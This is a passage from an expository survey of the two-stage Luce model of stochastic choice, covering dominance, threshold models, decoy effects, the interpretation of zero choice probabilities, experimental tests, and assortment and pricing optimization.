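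Extra options can still lower welfare in a threshold model. When Alice chooses between wine, with utility 6, and beer, with utility 4, her welfare is 5.2. Adding cider, with utility 5, lowers it to 5.13, because cider reduces the probability of wine more than that of beer. Neither wine nor beer becomes more likely to be chosen, so this doesn't count as choice overload. The loss is real only if her choices of cider and beer are mistakes. If they reflect passing changes in taste, W understates what she gains from the larger menu.

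### Partial orders that the result leaves out

The General Threshold-Luce Model does not cover every two-stage Luce model. When dominance is a strict partial order, a person keeps x and discards y from some menu exactly when some option dominates y but not x. Among the fruit baskets, F dominates G but not K, and H dominates K but not G. The person therefore keeps K and discards G from {F, G, K}, but keeps G and discards K from {H, G, K}. Alignment would require each of G and K to have higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

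The interval-order condition rules out this kind of conflict. When it holds, if she ever keeps x and discards y, every option that dominates x also dominates y, and at least one option dominates y but not x. We can therefore find aligned utilities by ranking the options by how many others dominate them. So the model covers all interval orders, including semiorders, but no other strict partial orders. It excludes the raffle tickets, Dan's four trips and the fruit baskets.

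Alignment is also a stronger condition than requiring each option to have higher utility than those it dominates. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* shows in an appendix that under this weaker requirement, the results about regularity still hold for strict partial orders, but the result about welfare does not.

Suppose Dan can choose a trip to Rome, with a utility of 50, or the same trip to Paris from either of two agencies, with a utility of 100. He chooses Rome with probability 50/250, or 20%. A third agency then offers the Paris trip for one dollar less, which gives it a utility of 101. This offer dominates the other two Paris trips but not the Rome trip, so Dan discards those two, and his probability of choosing Rome rises to 50/151, or 33%. His welfare falls from 90 to about 84. This happens even though dominance agrees with utility and is a semiorder, and property α holds.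 The utilities are not aligned, because Dan keeps Rome and discards a full-price Paris trip with twice Rome's utility.

Caliari and Petri attribute choice overload outside their model to limited attention. That explanation seems wrong for Dan, who drops the full-price trips because he has noticed a cheaper one. Strangely, a discount on Paris makes him more likely to choose Rome, because Luce's rule gives each of two copies of the Paris trip its own weight, and the discount removes one of them.

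### The decoy effect

The two-stage Luce model can violate regularity, but it cannot explain the best-known violations, which come from experiments with decoys. *Assortment and Price Optimization* nevertheless cites such experiments when it presents the model's ability to violate regularity as an attraction.

Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, film, lotteries and television sets, with each option described by two attributes. Every category had a *target* and a *competitor*, each better than the other on one attribute. They could add a *decoy* that was worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. With beer, for example, the target was 80 cents cheaper and the competitor scored 20 points higher for quality, and a decoy could score 10 points lower than the target.

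The effect was large when the experimenters compared different groups of students. In one comparison, 44% chose a particular car without a decoy and 66% chose it with one. The effect was weaker when 93 students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Students picked the decoy itself in 2% of choices. Excluding those choices, they switched between target and competitor 109 times, and 63% of these switches favoured the target when the decoy was present, which is statistically significant at the 5% level. If picking the decoy counts as a switch away from the target, the figure is 59% and is significant only at the 10% level. Huber and colleagues think the repeated task understates the effect because some students repeated their earlier answers.

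In the two-stage Luce model, adding the decoy should not change any student's probabilities of choosing the other options, because the target dominates the decoy and the model satisfies Independence of Dominated Alternatives. The group's average probabilities should not change either, however much the students' tastes differ, so the car's share should have stayed at 44%. If the occasional choices of the decoy were genuine and nothing dominated it, adding it would lower the probabilities of both the target and the competitor, in proportion to their utilities. When dominance agrees with utility, a violation of regularity requires more than three options, and these menus had only three.

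The two kinds of violation therefore have little in common.

| | Two-stage Luce model | Decoy effect |
|---|---|---|
| The new option | survives and has a positive probability | is almost never chosen |
| What it eliminates | options that it dominates | nothing |
| Which options gain | all the remaining ones, by the same factor | the target, at the competitor's expense |

An individual whose choices changed in this way would not fit even the general Luce model. Under that model, if she sometimes chooses the target and sometimes the competitor, both with and without the decoy, her odds of choosing one over the other must stay the same. A group of people could still fit the general model if the decoy led some of them to exclude the competitor. But then the first stage could not be based on dominance, because the decoy does not dominate the competitor.

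Huber and colleagues considered whether people first delete dominated options and then choose among the rest as if the deleted ones had never been there. They rejected this idea because adding the decoy changed choices among the remaining options. One of their alternative explanations is that the decoy changes how people weigh the attributes. For example, a beer of very low quality widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so the competitor's 20-point advantage may look smaller. Another is that people compare options in pairs, and someone who compares the decoy with the competitor first may eliminate the competitor before comparing it with the target. A third is that choosing between the target and the decoy is so easy that people who want to save effort make that choice and stop.

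The order of comparisons also matters in Dutta's *Gradual pairwise comparison and stochastic choice*, which models a person with a rational preference who makes easy comparisons before difficult ones. She may stop before finishing, and she then chooses with equal probability among the options she has not yet found inferior. This procedure can violate regularity even though her preference never changes.

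Later experiments suggest that the decoy effect depends on how people learn about the options. It appears when numbers describe the attributes, such as a toaster oven's scores of 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning, but typically not when people taste a drink or judge a hotel room's quality from a photograph. The two-stage model's prediction may therefore be more accurate in ordinary shopping than in the original experiment.

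### Near-duplicate options

Marketing researchers usually expect a new product to take customers mainly from similar products, but Huber and colleagues note that their decoys made a similar product more likely to be chosen. Debreu's example of the commuter and the two buses relies on the usual expectation. Eliminating dominated options doesn't solve the problem it raises when the buses are equally good, because neither dominates the other.

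Elimination does help if the commuter has even a slight reason to prefer one bus. Suppose the blue bus is a penny cheaper, so he never takes the red one when both are running, but he still drives half the time when only one bus, of either color, is running. The two-stage model fits these choices if all three options have equal utility and the blue bus dominates the red one. It then predicts that he drives half the time when all three options are available, as Debreu's critique suggests he should. But if the fares were the same, the model would predict that he drives only a third of the time, and it's hard to believe that a penny off one bus fare makes him drive more. The threshold models can't fit his choices when the blue bus is cheaper, just as they can't fit Dan's indecision between Paris and Rome.

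Near-duplicates also help explain why these models violate regularity. In the laptop shop, the two weakest laptops have a combined utility of 6 when both survive, which is more than the best laptop's utility. If they are almost identical, a customer may well treat them as a single option with a utility of about 3. Replacing them with a laptop of utility 5 would then lower the second laptop's chance of being chosen instead of raising it. In that case, the violation would come from Luce's rule rather than from how she eliminates options.

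Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, reduce the problem of duplicates without an elimination stage. In their basic model, a person deliberates with a fixed probability and takes the option she prefers most. Otherwise she follows Luce's rule, with weights that need not agree with her preference. Suppose the commuter prefers the car and deliberates 40% of the time. When he doesn't deliberate, his weights are 1 for the car and 5 for each bus. With one bus he drives half the time, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5. A second bus lowers this only to 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/11, or about 45%. The basic model satisfies regularity because both deliberation and Luce's rule do, but they show that an extension with random product availability can violate regularity and produce decoy effects.

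In 2014, Faruk Gul, Paulo Natenzon and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different extension of Luce's rule for options that share attributes, as the two buses do. Echenique and Saito point out that this extension does not allow choice probabilities of zero, so it cannot describe Alice's choices.

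## What a zero reveals and what data can test

In the two-stage Luce model, Alice never chooses soda when wine is available because soda does not survive the first stage. We can't tell from this whether she ignores soda or looks at it and rejects it. It is also hard to know that her probability of choosing soda is exactly zero, because someone who chooses it occasionally may never do so while an observer is recording her choices.

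### Three readings of the first stage

Horan interprets a zero probability as deliberate inattention. Considering an option takes effort, and when wine is on the menu, soda is unlikely to be worth that effort. The logit version of Luce's rule makes this precise if we assume that each drink's value has a random part that Alice learns only by considering the drink. The expected value of the best drink she considers is then the logarithm of the total utility of the drinks she considers, plus a constant. Considering soda as well as beer raises this from log 4 to log 7, a gain of 0.56. Considering soda as well as wine raises it from log 6 to log 9, a gain of 0.41. If the effort of considering each drink is equivalent to losing 0.45 in value, she considers soda alongside beer but not alongside wine.

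For pairs, this is the same as Echenique and Saito's threshold model, because the gain depends only on the ratio of the two utilities. A cost of 0.45 corresponds to a threshold 1+α of about 1.76. The two accounts differ in larger menus. Suppose the menu has wine, cider and beer, with utilities of 6, 5 and 4. Also considering beer adds only log 15 − log 11 = 0.31, which is less than the cost, so Alice ignores it. But she would consider beer if the only other option were wine, or if it were cider, so wine and cider eliminate beer only jointly. This violates Probabilistic β, so someone who weighed these costs and benefits exactly would not fit the two-stage model. Deliberate inattention fits the model only if Alice uses a rule of thumb, comparing each option with one rival at a time.

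Alice may instead consider soda and see at once that it is worse than wine, as anyone would with the fruit baskets. This is close to inattention. Ok and Tserenjigmid describe a person in the two-stage model as paying no attention to dominated options, but they class the model as an elimination procedure rather than a model of limited attention.

On the third reading, Alice definitely prefers wine to soda but has no settled preference between the drinks in the other two pairs, so she leaves those choices to chance. Echenique and Saito suggest this reading, and Ok and Tserenjigmid proved that every two-stage Luce model is consistent with it. But they call their test necessary but not sufficient, because anyone who sometimes chooses each option in every menu passes it, whatever makes her choices vary.

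We cannot use choice probabilities to distinguish these readings, because the formula contains only the utilities and the set of survivors. Even a procedure without a fixed first stage can produce the same probabilities. In Tversky's 1972 model of *elimination by aspects*, each option has a set of attributes, and each attribute has a weight. The person draws an attribute with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with the remaining attributes until one option is left.

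Savage's child has to choose between a pony, a plain bicycle and the same bicycle with a bell. Suppose the attributes "pony" and "bicycle" each have weight 1 and "bell" has weight 0.1. When all three options are available, the child draws "pony" with probability 1/2.1 and takes the pony. Drawing "bell" leaves only the better bicycle. Drawing "bicycle" leaves both bicycles, but the only attribute left to draw is then "bell", which eliminates the plain one. The child therefore takes the better bicycle with probability 1.1/2.1 and never takes the plain one. For every menu, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a two-stage Luce model in which the better bicycle dominates the plain one and the utilities are 1 for the pony, 1 for the plain bicycle and 1.1 for the better one.

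Alice's choices also fit someone whose ranking of the drinks varies from evening to evening, or someone who likes beer best but often overlooks it.

### Evidence other than choices

If Alice ignores soda to save effort, she should rarely look at it when wine is on the menu, and she might sometimes choose it if considering it became easier. If she rejects soda because it is worse than wine, she has to look at it at least briefly, and making it easier to consider should not change her choices. Neither test is conclusive. A regular customer knows that the bar has soda without looking, and someone can look at an option without considering it.

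*Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) lists several studies that use such data. Reutskaja and colleagues (2011) tracked eye movements and found evidence that people search through the options until they find one that is good enough. Gabaix and colleagues (2006) tracked mouse movements to find out which information people consulted. De Los Santos and colleagues (2012) used web-browsing records to show that online shoppers consider relatively few websites. Other researchers ask people which options they considered, or assume that advertising affects what people consider but not what they prefer.

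These methods help to separate inattention from the other two readings. Those two explain soda the same way but differ on whether Alice is undecided between wine and beer or has trouble telling which is better. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* describes a relevant 2023 experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti. Many subjects showed incomplete preferences, and their choices contained more inconsistencies when the experimenters forced them to choose.

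### How many choices a zero requires

An option with a true choice probability of 5% has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never being chosen in 20 independent trials. If Alice chooses wine over soda 20 times out of 20, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities of choosing soda above about 14%. Ruling out a probability of 5% would take 59 trials in which she never chooses soda, and ruling out 1% would take 299.

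In the two-stage model, Alice can choose soda over wine with probability 0, 1/3 or 1, but not 1/20. If the true probability were 1/20, she would still never choose soda in 36% of experiments with 20 trials, and the model would seem to fit perfectly. If an experiment had ten options, with 20 trials for each of the 45 pairs, and the less popular option in every pair had a true probability of 0.05, we would expect one option to appear dominated in about 16 pairs.

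More trials reduce this problem but make it more likely that the data include a mistake. Suppose Alice discards soda but orders it by mistake one time in a hundred. The chance of at least one mistake is 18% in 20 trials and 95% in 300. If we take the model literally, a single mistake refutes dominance, so an analyst has to allow for errors. But a model with errors allows small positive probabilities, which makes it harder to distinguish from models without dominance.

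Twenty trials per pair can be enough to reject Luce's rule without the elimination stage. Suppose Alice chooses wine over beer 12 times out of 20, beer over soda 11 times out of 20, and wine over soda every time. Under Luce's rule, the utilities that best fit these 60 choices imply that she chooses soda over wine about 14% of the time. A likelihood-ratio test rejects this fit (p ≈ 0.002). It is much harder to show that the two-stage model is better than a rival in which her probability of choosing soda over wine is small but positive.

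A frequency between the permitted values would be strong evidence against the two-stage model. If Alice chose soda over wine twice in 20 trials, wine could not dominate soda unless she had made mistakes. If neither drink dominated the other, she would have only a 1.8% chance of choosing soda at most twice.

### Zero market shares

Economists who estimate demand have the same problem with products that nobody buys. In the logit model, a product's logit value equals the logarithm of its market share minus the logarithm of the share of customers who buy nothing. Analysts regress this value on price and other attributes, but they cannot compute it for a product with no sales because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

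Replacing the zero with a small number makes the result depend on which number the analyst picks. If none of 1,000 customers bought a product, the analyst could replace its zero share with 1/2,000, which has a logarithm of −7.6, or with one millionth, which has a logarithm of −13.8. Dropping the product from the data creates a different bias. An expensive product is more likely to have some sales if it is attractive in ways the data do not record. The expensive products that remain are therefore unusually attractive, and customers seem to mind high prices less than they actually do.

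Gandhi, Lu and Shi assume instead that every product has a positive probability of being chosen, and that zeros appear because the number of customers is finite. They estimate demand from upper and lower bounds that account for sampling error, rather than replacing each zero with a single number. When they applied this method to supermarket scanner data, the estimated price elasticities roughly doubled.

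In the two-stage model, by contrast, a zero share can reflect a true probability of zero. Cutting the product's price could show which explanation is right. If the zero is a sampling accident, expected sales rise smoothly as the price falls. If another product dominates it, sales stay at zero until the price is low enough to end the dominance, and then jump. Under Echenique and Saito's threshold model, a single customer choosing between the two products would go from never buying the discounted one to buying it with probability at least 1/(2+α). If customers have different thresholds, the jump in total sales would be less abrupt.

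Market shares also combine the choices of many people, which can hide dominance. If a bar offers only wine and soda, and half its customers always choose wine while the other half always choose soda, each drink gets half the sales. Neither has a zero share, even though every customer eliminates one of them.

### Testing the models on some of the menus

Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more, too many for an experiment with repeated trials to cover. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that Cyclical Independence still characterises the general Luce model when only some menus are observed, as long as we apply it to every cycle that those menus form. They use this result to ask which experiments would let us refute the model, identify the utilities, or predict choices from other menus.

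An experiment can refute the model only if its menus form a cycle that visits each option once and uses at least two different menus. Some common designs have no such cycle. In a *star* design, people choose between a reference option and each of the other options, but never between two of the others. Whatever they choose, we can fit Luce's rule perfectly by giving the reference option a utility of 1 and each other option a utility equal to its odds against the reference. The fit is therefore no evidence for the rule. But if the rule is correct, a star design identifies all the utilities, because every other option is compared with the same reference.

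Suppose an experimenter wants to compare a reference snack with six others. Pairing the reference snack with each of the others forms a star of six pairs. Grouping the six snacks into three couples and adding a comparison within each couple creates three triangles that share the reference snack. Each triangle gives one test of Luce's rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm call such a design efficient because removing any pair would leave some utilities unidentified or some data untested. Using all 21 possible pairs instead of these nine would give 15 independent tests instead of three.

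Zeros make these calculations less reliable because the experimenter has to pick the menus before knowing which options people will never choose. If someone never chooses the fifth snack over the reference snack, the fifth snack's triangle no longer provides a test. A menu from which a person always chooses the same option adds nothing to a test of Luce's rule.

Two experiments can also test Luce's rule together when neither can test it alone. Suppose one laboratory offers the buyer of raffle tickets the pairs {x, y} and {y, z}, and another offers her {z, w} and {w, x}. Luce's rule fits each laboratory's data perfectly, but in the pooled data the four pairs form the ring that violates the Quadruple Product rule, so no utilities fit.

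To predict choices from a new menu, we need a chain of observed choices linking its options. From data on wine against beer and beer against soda, we can calculate the odds of wine against soda, but only if we assume that both survive elimination. We can't tell from these two pairs whether wine dominates soda, so we would predict that Alice chooses soda one time in three.

This is a limitation of the General Product Rule, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's name for their version of Cyclical Independence. The rule tests the second stage and takes the zeros as given, but the two-stage model also restricts the zeros. If we have data only on pairs, we can test this restriction directly. If a chain of observed dominance leads from x to z, and we have also observed the pair {x, z}, the person must always choose x from that pair. When this holds for every chain, and the odds multiply to 1 around every cycle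 of comparable options, some two-stage Luce model fits the data. We can construct one by letting x dominate z whenever such a chain leads from x to z.

A zero is harder to interpret in a larger menu, because it doesn't show which option dominates the unchosen one. If Alice never chooses soda from a menu that also has wine and beer, either wine or beer could dominate it.

Exclusion by rank needs a different test on partial data. Luce's product formula compares a menu with a smaller menu inside it, so data on pairs alone cannot violate it. Alice's choices from pairs therefore satisfy the formula, even though they do not fit any ranking. They do violate the cycle equation of Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues, which is a complete test for any collection of menus.

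Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues also show that this equation implies the product formula. Let x and y be options in a menu A, which is contained in a larger menu B. The equation for a cycle of two options is p(x, A) × p(y, B) = p(x, B) × p(y, A). Summing over every y in A gives p(x, A) × p(A, B) = p(x, B), which is the product formula. The converse holds only if we observe every menu.

For models of random attention, Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, developed a statistical test that needs data on only some of the menus. It assumes that the distribution of preferences does not change with the menu, and restricts how attention can change. Data on more menus could still contradict a model that fits the observed ones, so Aguiar and colleagues designed their experiment to cover every menu.

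### An experiment that varied the cost of attention

That experiment bears on whether people ignore options to save effort, though it does not fit a two-stage Luce model. Aguiar and colleagues recruited 2,135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and recorded 12,297 choices among lotteries. Participants had to solve a simple task to understand the lotteries. Each participant faced a single menu at three levels of difficulty, from hardest to easiest, but the instructions did not mention that the menu stayed the same. Every menu included a default option that was worse than the lotteries.

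The researchers tested four models, allowing preferences to differ between people in each. Two were the random utility model and Manzini and Mariotti's model, in which a person notices each option independently. The other two, Brady and Rehbeck's model (also known as *logit attention*) and Aguiar's 2017 model of random categorization, generalise Manzini and Mariotti's model in different ways.

| Model | High cost | Medium cost | Low cost |
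|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | not rejected | rejected | not rejected |
| Manzini and Mariotti | not rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Random categorization | not rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Logit attention | not rejected | not rejected | not rejected |

Random utility also failed when the researchers combined the data from all three cost levels, but logit attention did not. Under random utility, people's preferences would have had to change between the high-cost and low-cost rounds, which is implausible because the lotteries were the same. Under logit attention, the data were consistent with stable preferences and changing attention. The researchers estimated that inattention could have led 24% of people to a worse choice when the cost was high, 17% when it was medium and 4% when it was low. These figures come from a 2019 draft. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar,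 Boccardi and colleagues, 2023), the published version, also rejects random utility and does not reject logit attention.

The experiment is good evidence that people consider fewer options when options are harder to consider. But Horan has a different kind of inattention in mind. In the two-stage model, a person discards only options that something better dominates, so inattention never makes her miss a dominating option. In the experiment, people seem to have missed options that they would have preferred. If "dominated" meant objectively worse, nobody who followed the two-stage model would ever choose the default. Under logit attention, people choose it whenever they consider nothing else.

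The models also differ in how the default's probability changes as the menu grows. It always falls under logit attention but can rise in the two-stage model. In the laptop shop, adding the best laptop raises a customer's probability of leaving without buying from 1/11 to 1/10, because the new laptop eliminates two others. Aguiar and colleagues found no statistical support for such an increase, but this does not count against the two-stage model, which predicts one only for certain menus and utilities. They did find that adding an option made another more likely to be chosen, but only at the medium cost, where random utility failed.

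### Repeated choices between gambles

Experiments that record many choices by the same person provide the data closest to what the two-stage model describes. Tversky ran one in 1969 with eight people, who each chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles, with other choices in between. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated it in 2011 with 18 more. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* combines the two groups and applies Ok and Tserenjigmid's test of whether a person's choices fit a transitive preference at every value of λ.

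Nine of the 26 people passed at every λ. Two others came close, with an index of 0.93, while three scored below 0.2. Every two-stage Luce model in which dominating options have higher utility passes the test at every λ, so such a model could exactly fit at most these nine people. A threshold model could fit at most eight, because it requires strong stochastic transitivity and only eight people satisfied even the moderate version. Random utility could fit more people, since 16 of the 26 satisfied the condition that characterises it for pairwise choices among five options.

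These counts treat the observed frequencies as true probabilities, which biases them against all the models. Someone who is equally likely to choose either option from any pair would pass the test if we knew her true probabilities. But with three options and 20 trials per pair, there is a 14% chance that each option wins a majority against the next in a cycle, which would make her fail. With five gambles, there are ten sets of three in which this could happen.

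We can also use the results to check the zeros separately from the odds. When λ is very small, the test depends only on whether observed dominance is transitive, as every two-stage Luce model requires. The reported results imply that 25 of the 26 people passed. But the test is easy to pass with few zeros, and someone who chose both gambles in every pair at least once has no zeros and would pass automatically.

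*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* also applies the test to a 2022 experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck with 144 people, 27 options and 79 pairs. People assigned a probability to each option in a pair instead of choosing repeatedly, so a zero was a deliberate decision rather than a sampling accident. Only one person passed the test at every λ, and 122 failed at every λ. One of those 122, for example, assigned probability 1 to the second option over the eleventh, the eleventh over the first and the first over the twelfth, but also to the twelfth over the second.

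No two-stage Luce model fits the 122 people who fail at every λ, even if dominated options can have higher utility. One more person failed at very small values of λ, which leaves 21 of the 144 whose zeros are consistent with a dominance relation. The failure rate is much higher than in the earlier experiment. With 79 pairs instead of 10, people had more opportunities to contradict themselves, and a single contradiction is enough to fail.

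Most of the 122 people tended to assign a probability of one to a single option in each pair. In the two-stage model, this means they found the other option clearly inferior. But someone who is undecided and dislikes leaving the outcome to chance could also pick one option and give it a probability of one. Her exact zeros would not be evidence of dominance.

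## Choosing which products to offer

It is hard to show from sales alone that one product dominates another, but a seller can sometimes tell by comparing their features. *Assortment and Price Optimization Under the Two-Stage Luce model*, by Alvaro Flores, Gerardo Berbeglia and Pascal Van Hentenryck, gives the example of a company that sells phone plans. One plan dominates another if it costs less per month and is at least as good in every other feature. The company has to decide which plans to offer. Researchers call this the *assortment problem*, and solving it is the main practical use of the two-stage Luce model.

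### Expected revenue

Suppose the seller earns r(x) when a customer buys product x. A customer can also take the outside option of buying nothing, which has utility u₀ and earns the seller nothing. If the seller offers the set S, the expected revenue per customer is

R(S) = Σ r(x)u(x) / (u₀ + Σ u(x)), with both sums over every x in c(S).

Removing the dominated products from S doesn't change what customers buy, so the seller earns the same from S as from c(S). The seller can therefore ignore every set in which one product dominates another.

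Flores and colleagues give an example with three products, A, B and C, which earn $88, $47 and $46 and have utilities of 13, 26 and 15. The outside option has utility 55, and customers follow Echenique and Saito's threshold model with α = 0.6. B dominates both others, because 26 is more than 1.6 × 15 = 24, while neither A nor C dominates the other. This leaves four sets to consider.

| Products offered | Chance of a sale | Expected revenue |
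|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | $16.82 |
| B | 32% | $15.09 |
| C | 21% | $9.86 |
| A and C | 34% | $22.10 |

The seller does best by offering A and C and leaving out B, the product that customers like most.

The problem is easier under Luce's rule alone. When the seller adds a product, the new expected revenue is a weighted average of the old one and the product's own revenue, so expected revenue rises whenever the product earns more than the set's current expected revenue. The best set therefore contains every product that earns more than some cutoff. To find it, the seller only has to rank the products by revenue and compare the sets containing the top one, the top two, and so on.

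This shortcut fails when there is dominance. In the example, it compares A alone, A with B, and all three products. Only B sells in the last two sets, so the best of the three is A alone, which earns 24% less than A and C together. A seller who ignored dominance completely would do even worse: they would offer all three products, expecting to earn $28.04, but would earn $15.09.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose one product earns $100 and has utility 10, a hundred others each earn $90 and have utility 5, and the outside option has utility 90. With the same α, the first product dominates all the others. Every set that respects the revenue order includes it, and so earns $10. Offering only the hundred others earns about $76.

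Flores and colleagues also tested the shortcut on 12,000 randomly generated cases. On average it lost about 3% of the possible revenue with five products and 6.5% with thirty, but the worst loss was 95%. They drew the dominance relations at random, without regard to utility, so these averages may not apply to real shops.

In the two-stage model, the shortcut fails because adding a profitable product can stop customers from buying others. The model can also violate regularity, but that alone is not enough to explain the failure. Berbeglia, Suzuki and Tam (2026), in *Assortment optimization under the perception-adjusted Luce model*, study another extension of Luce's rule that can violate regularity. In that model, customers look at products in a fixed order of levels. At each level, they choose each product with a probability equal to its share of the utility of everything on offer, including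 the outside option, and they move on if they choose nothing. Berbeglia and colleagues prove that some best set always follows the revenue order within each level.

### Finding the best set

Thirty products can be combined into over a billion sets, so checking every set is impractical. Flores and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of products.

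We can start with an easier question: can the seller earn at least some target R? Multiplying out the formula for expected revenue shows that a set without dominance reaches the target exactly when

Σ u(x)(r(x) − R) ≥ R × u₀, with the sum over every x in the set.

So we give each product the weight u(x)(r(x) − R), drop any product whose weight is negative, and find the heaviest set in which no product dominates another. For a target of $20, the weights are 884 for A, 702 for B and 390 for C. The heaviest set is A and C, with a weight of 1,274. This is more than 20 × 55 = 1,100, so the seller can earn $20. For a target of $25, A and C are still the heaviest set, but their weight of 1,134 is less than the required 25 × 55 = 1,375. The highest target the seller can reach is $22.10.

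To find the heaviest set, we draw a point for each product and a line between any two products if one dominates the other. If no product in a set dominates another, no line joins two of its points, and the set is called an *independent set*. Finding the heaviest independent set is very hard for graphs in general, but dominance is transitive, so this graph is a *comparability graph*. (Graph theorists call two products comparable when one dominates the other, which is the opposite of how we have used the word.) Rolf Möhring showed in 1985 that the heaviest independent set in a comparability graph can be found in polynomial time.

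Transitivity lets us use ladders of products, in which each product dominates all those below it. A set without dominance contains at most one product from any ladder. Suppose we assign an amount to each ladder so that, for every product, the amounts on the ladders containing it add up to at least its weight. Then no set without dominance can weigh more than the total of these amounts. By a weighted version of Dilworth's theorem on partial orders, the smallest possible total equals the weight of the heaviest set without dominance, and standard network flow methods can find that set. With the $20 target, we can assign 884 to the ladder of B and A, and 390 to the ladder of B and C. The total is 1,274, which confirms that no set without dominance is heavier than A and C.

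The last step is to find the best target without trying infinitely many values. Nimrod Megiddo's 1979 method does this by running the algorithm for the heaviest set with the target R left unknown. The algorithm only adds and compares weights, and each weight is a linear function of R, so the outcome of any comparison changes at no more than one value of R. Testing that value as a target shows whether the best revenue is above or below it, which settles the comparison. The whole calculation still takes polynomial time, and each of the random cases took less than half a second.

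This depends on every customer having the same first stage. In *Consider or Choose?* (2023), customers differ in which products they consider, and the second stage is as simple as possible. The best set of products to offer is still hard to approximate unless the number of different consideration sets has a fixed limit.

### When shelf space is limited

A shop may have room for only a few products. Under Luce's rule alone, the seller can still find the best set in polynomial time. Flores and colleagues prove that this limit makes the problem *NP-hard* in the two-stage model, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

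To see why, suppose every product has utility 1 and the outside option has a utility so high that the denominator of R(S) hardly depends on the set. The seller then needs the set with the highest total revenue that fits on the shelf and in which no product dominates another. In 2017, Kalra and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is NP-hard even when the products fall into two groups and dominance only runs from the first group to the second.

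Two special cases remain tractable. In one, whenever product i dominates product j, i has higher utility than j, and every product with higher utility than i also dominates j. Both threshold models meet these conditions. The seller takes each product k in turn as the one with the highest utility in the set, and removes everything that k dominates or that has higher utility than k. If no two products have the same utility, none of the remaining products dominates another, because k would also dominate the dominated product and the seller would already have removed it. Luce's rule then applies to all the remaining products, so the seller can use the existing method for limited space. With n products, the seller solves n ordinary problems and takes the best answer.

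In the other special case, dominance forms one or more separate trees, in which each product has at most one immediate dominator. The calculation starts at the bottom. For each product and each number of shelf places, it finds the heaviest set that can be chosen from that product and those below it. This set either consists of the product alone or leaves it out and divides the places among the branches below. Megiddo's method then finds the best expected revenue as before.

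Dan's four trips belong to this second case, because each discounted trip dominates only the full-price trip to the same city. The same structure arises whenever a seller picks each product's price from a list, as long as different products don't dominate each other.

### Setting prices

When the seller can set any prices, those prices affect which products are dominated as well as how much each one sells. Flores and colleagues analyse this pricing problem under Echenique and Saito's threshold model. They ignore costs, so the seller maximises revenue. A product with quality q and price p has utility e^(q − p).

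Under Luce's rule alone, every product should have the same price, 1 + R, where R is the resulting expected revenue. If the seller raises a product's price p by a small amount ε, each buyer pays ε more, but the product's utility falls by a fraction ε. Each lost sale costs the seller p, but the customer then chooses again from everything available, which brings in R on average. The gain and the loss balance when p − R = 1, whatever the product's quality.

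However, a common price may cause one product to dominate another. Suppose three laptops have qualities of 2, 1.5 and 1, the outside option has utility 1, and 1+α is 2. At any common price, the best laptop has e, or about 2.7, times the utility of the basic one and therefore dominates it. With a common price, the seller can earn at most 1.25, by charging 2.25 and selling only the better two. By charging the optimal prices, which differ between laptops, the seller can sell all three and earn 1.36.

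| Laptop | Quality | Optimal price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 2.47 | 0.63 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 2.36 | 0.42 |
| Basic | 1 | 2.16 | 0.31 |

The middle laptop is priced at 1 + R, as under Luce's rule. The best one costs more and the basic one less, so that their utilities differ by a factor of exactly 2, the largest ratio at which neither dominates the other.

The general solution has the same form. If a common price causes no dominance, it is optimal. Otherwise, the seller charges more than 1 + R for the most attractive product, less than 1 + R for the least attractive, and 1 + R for those in between. The abstract mentions only one product priced above 1 + R and one below, but the theorem allows several of each. Within each group, all products have the same utility.

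Two arguments explain most of this result. First, the seller should offer the highest-quality products, though not necessarily every product. If the seller offers a lower-quality product but not a better one, it can swap them and raise the price by the difference in quality. This increases revenue without changing utility or dominance. Second, for any two products with a fixed total utility, revenue is highest when their prices are equal. The seller should therefore make prices differ only as much as needed to prevent dominance.

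In one of Flores and colleagues' examples, one product has quality 2 and ten others have quality 1, with the same α and outside option as for the laptops. If the seller offers them all at a common price, the best product dominates the rest and the seller earns at most 1. Withdrawing the best product and charging 2.75 for the others raises this to 1.75. The optimal prices, 3.15 for the best product and 2.85 for the others, earn 1.90, so charging different prices gains about 9% over a common price. Charging 1.8 for the best product and 1.4 for the others earns 1.30, which is 30% more than offering everything at a common price but less than the seller could earn by withdrawing the best product.

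The gain can be much larger when α is small. If α is zero, customers consider only the products with the highest utility, so a seller who charges the same price for a hundred products of slightly different quality can sell only one of them. Adjusting the prices slightly would make all the products equally attractive and multiply revenue almost a hundredfold if most customers buy nothing.

Optimal prices are also fragile, because they put the extreme products exactly at the threshold. If 1+α for the laptops were 1.99 instead of 2, nobody would buy the basic laptop at these prices. Revenue would fall to 1.24, slightly less than the seller could earn with a common price.

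Wang (2022), in *The Threshold Effects on Consumer Choice and Pricing Decisions*, adds costs to a threshold model and finds instead that high-cost products should all have the same profit margin, while low-cost products should be priced to be equally attractive. When firms compete on price, there may be zero, one, two or infinitely many equilibria, depending on how strong the threshold effect is.

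### Learning dominance from sales

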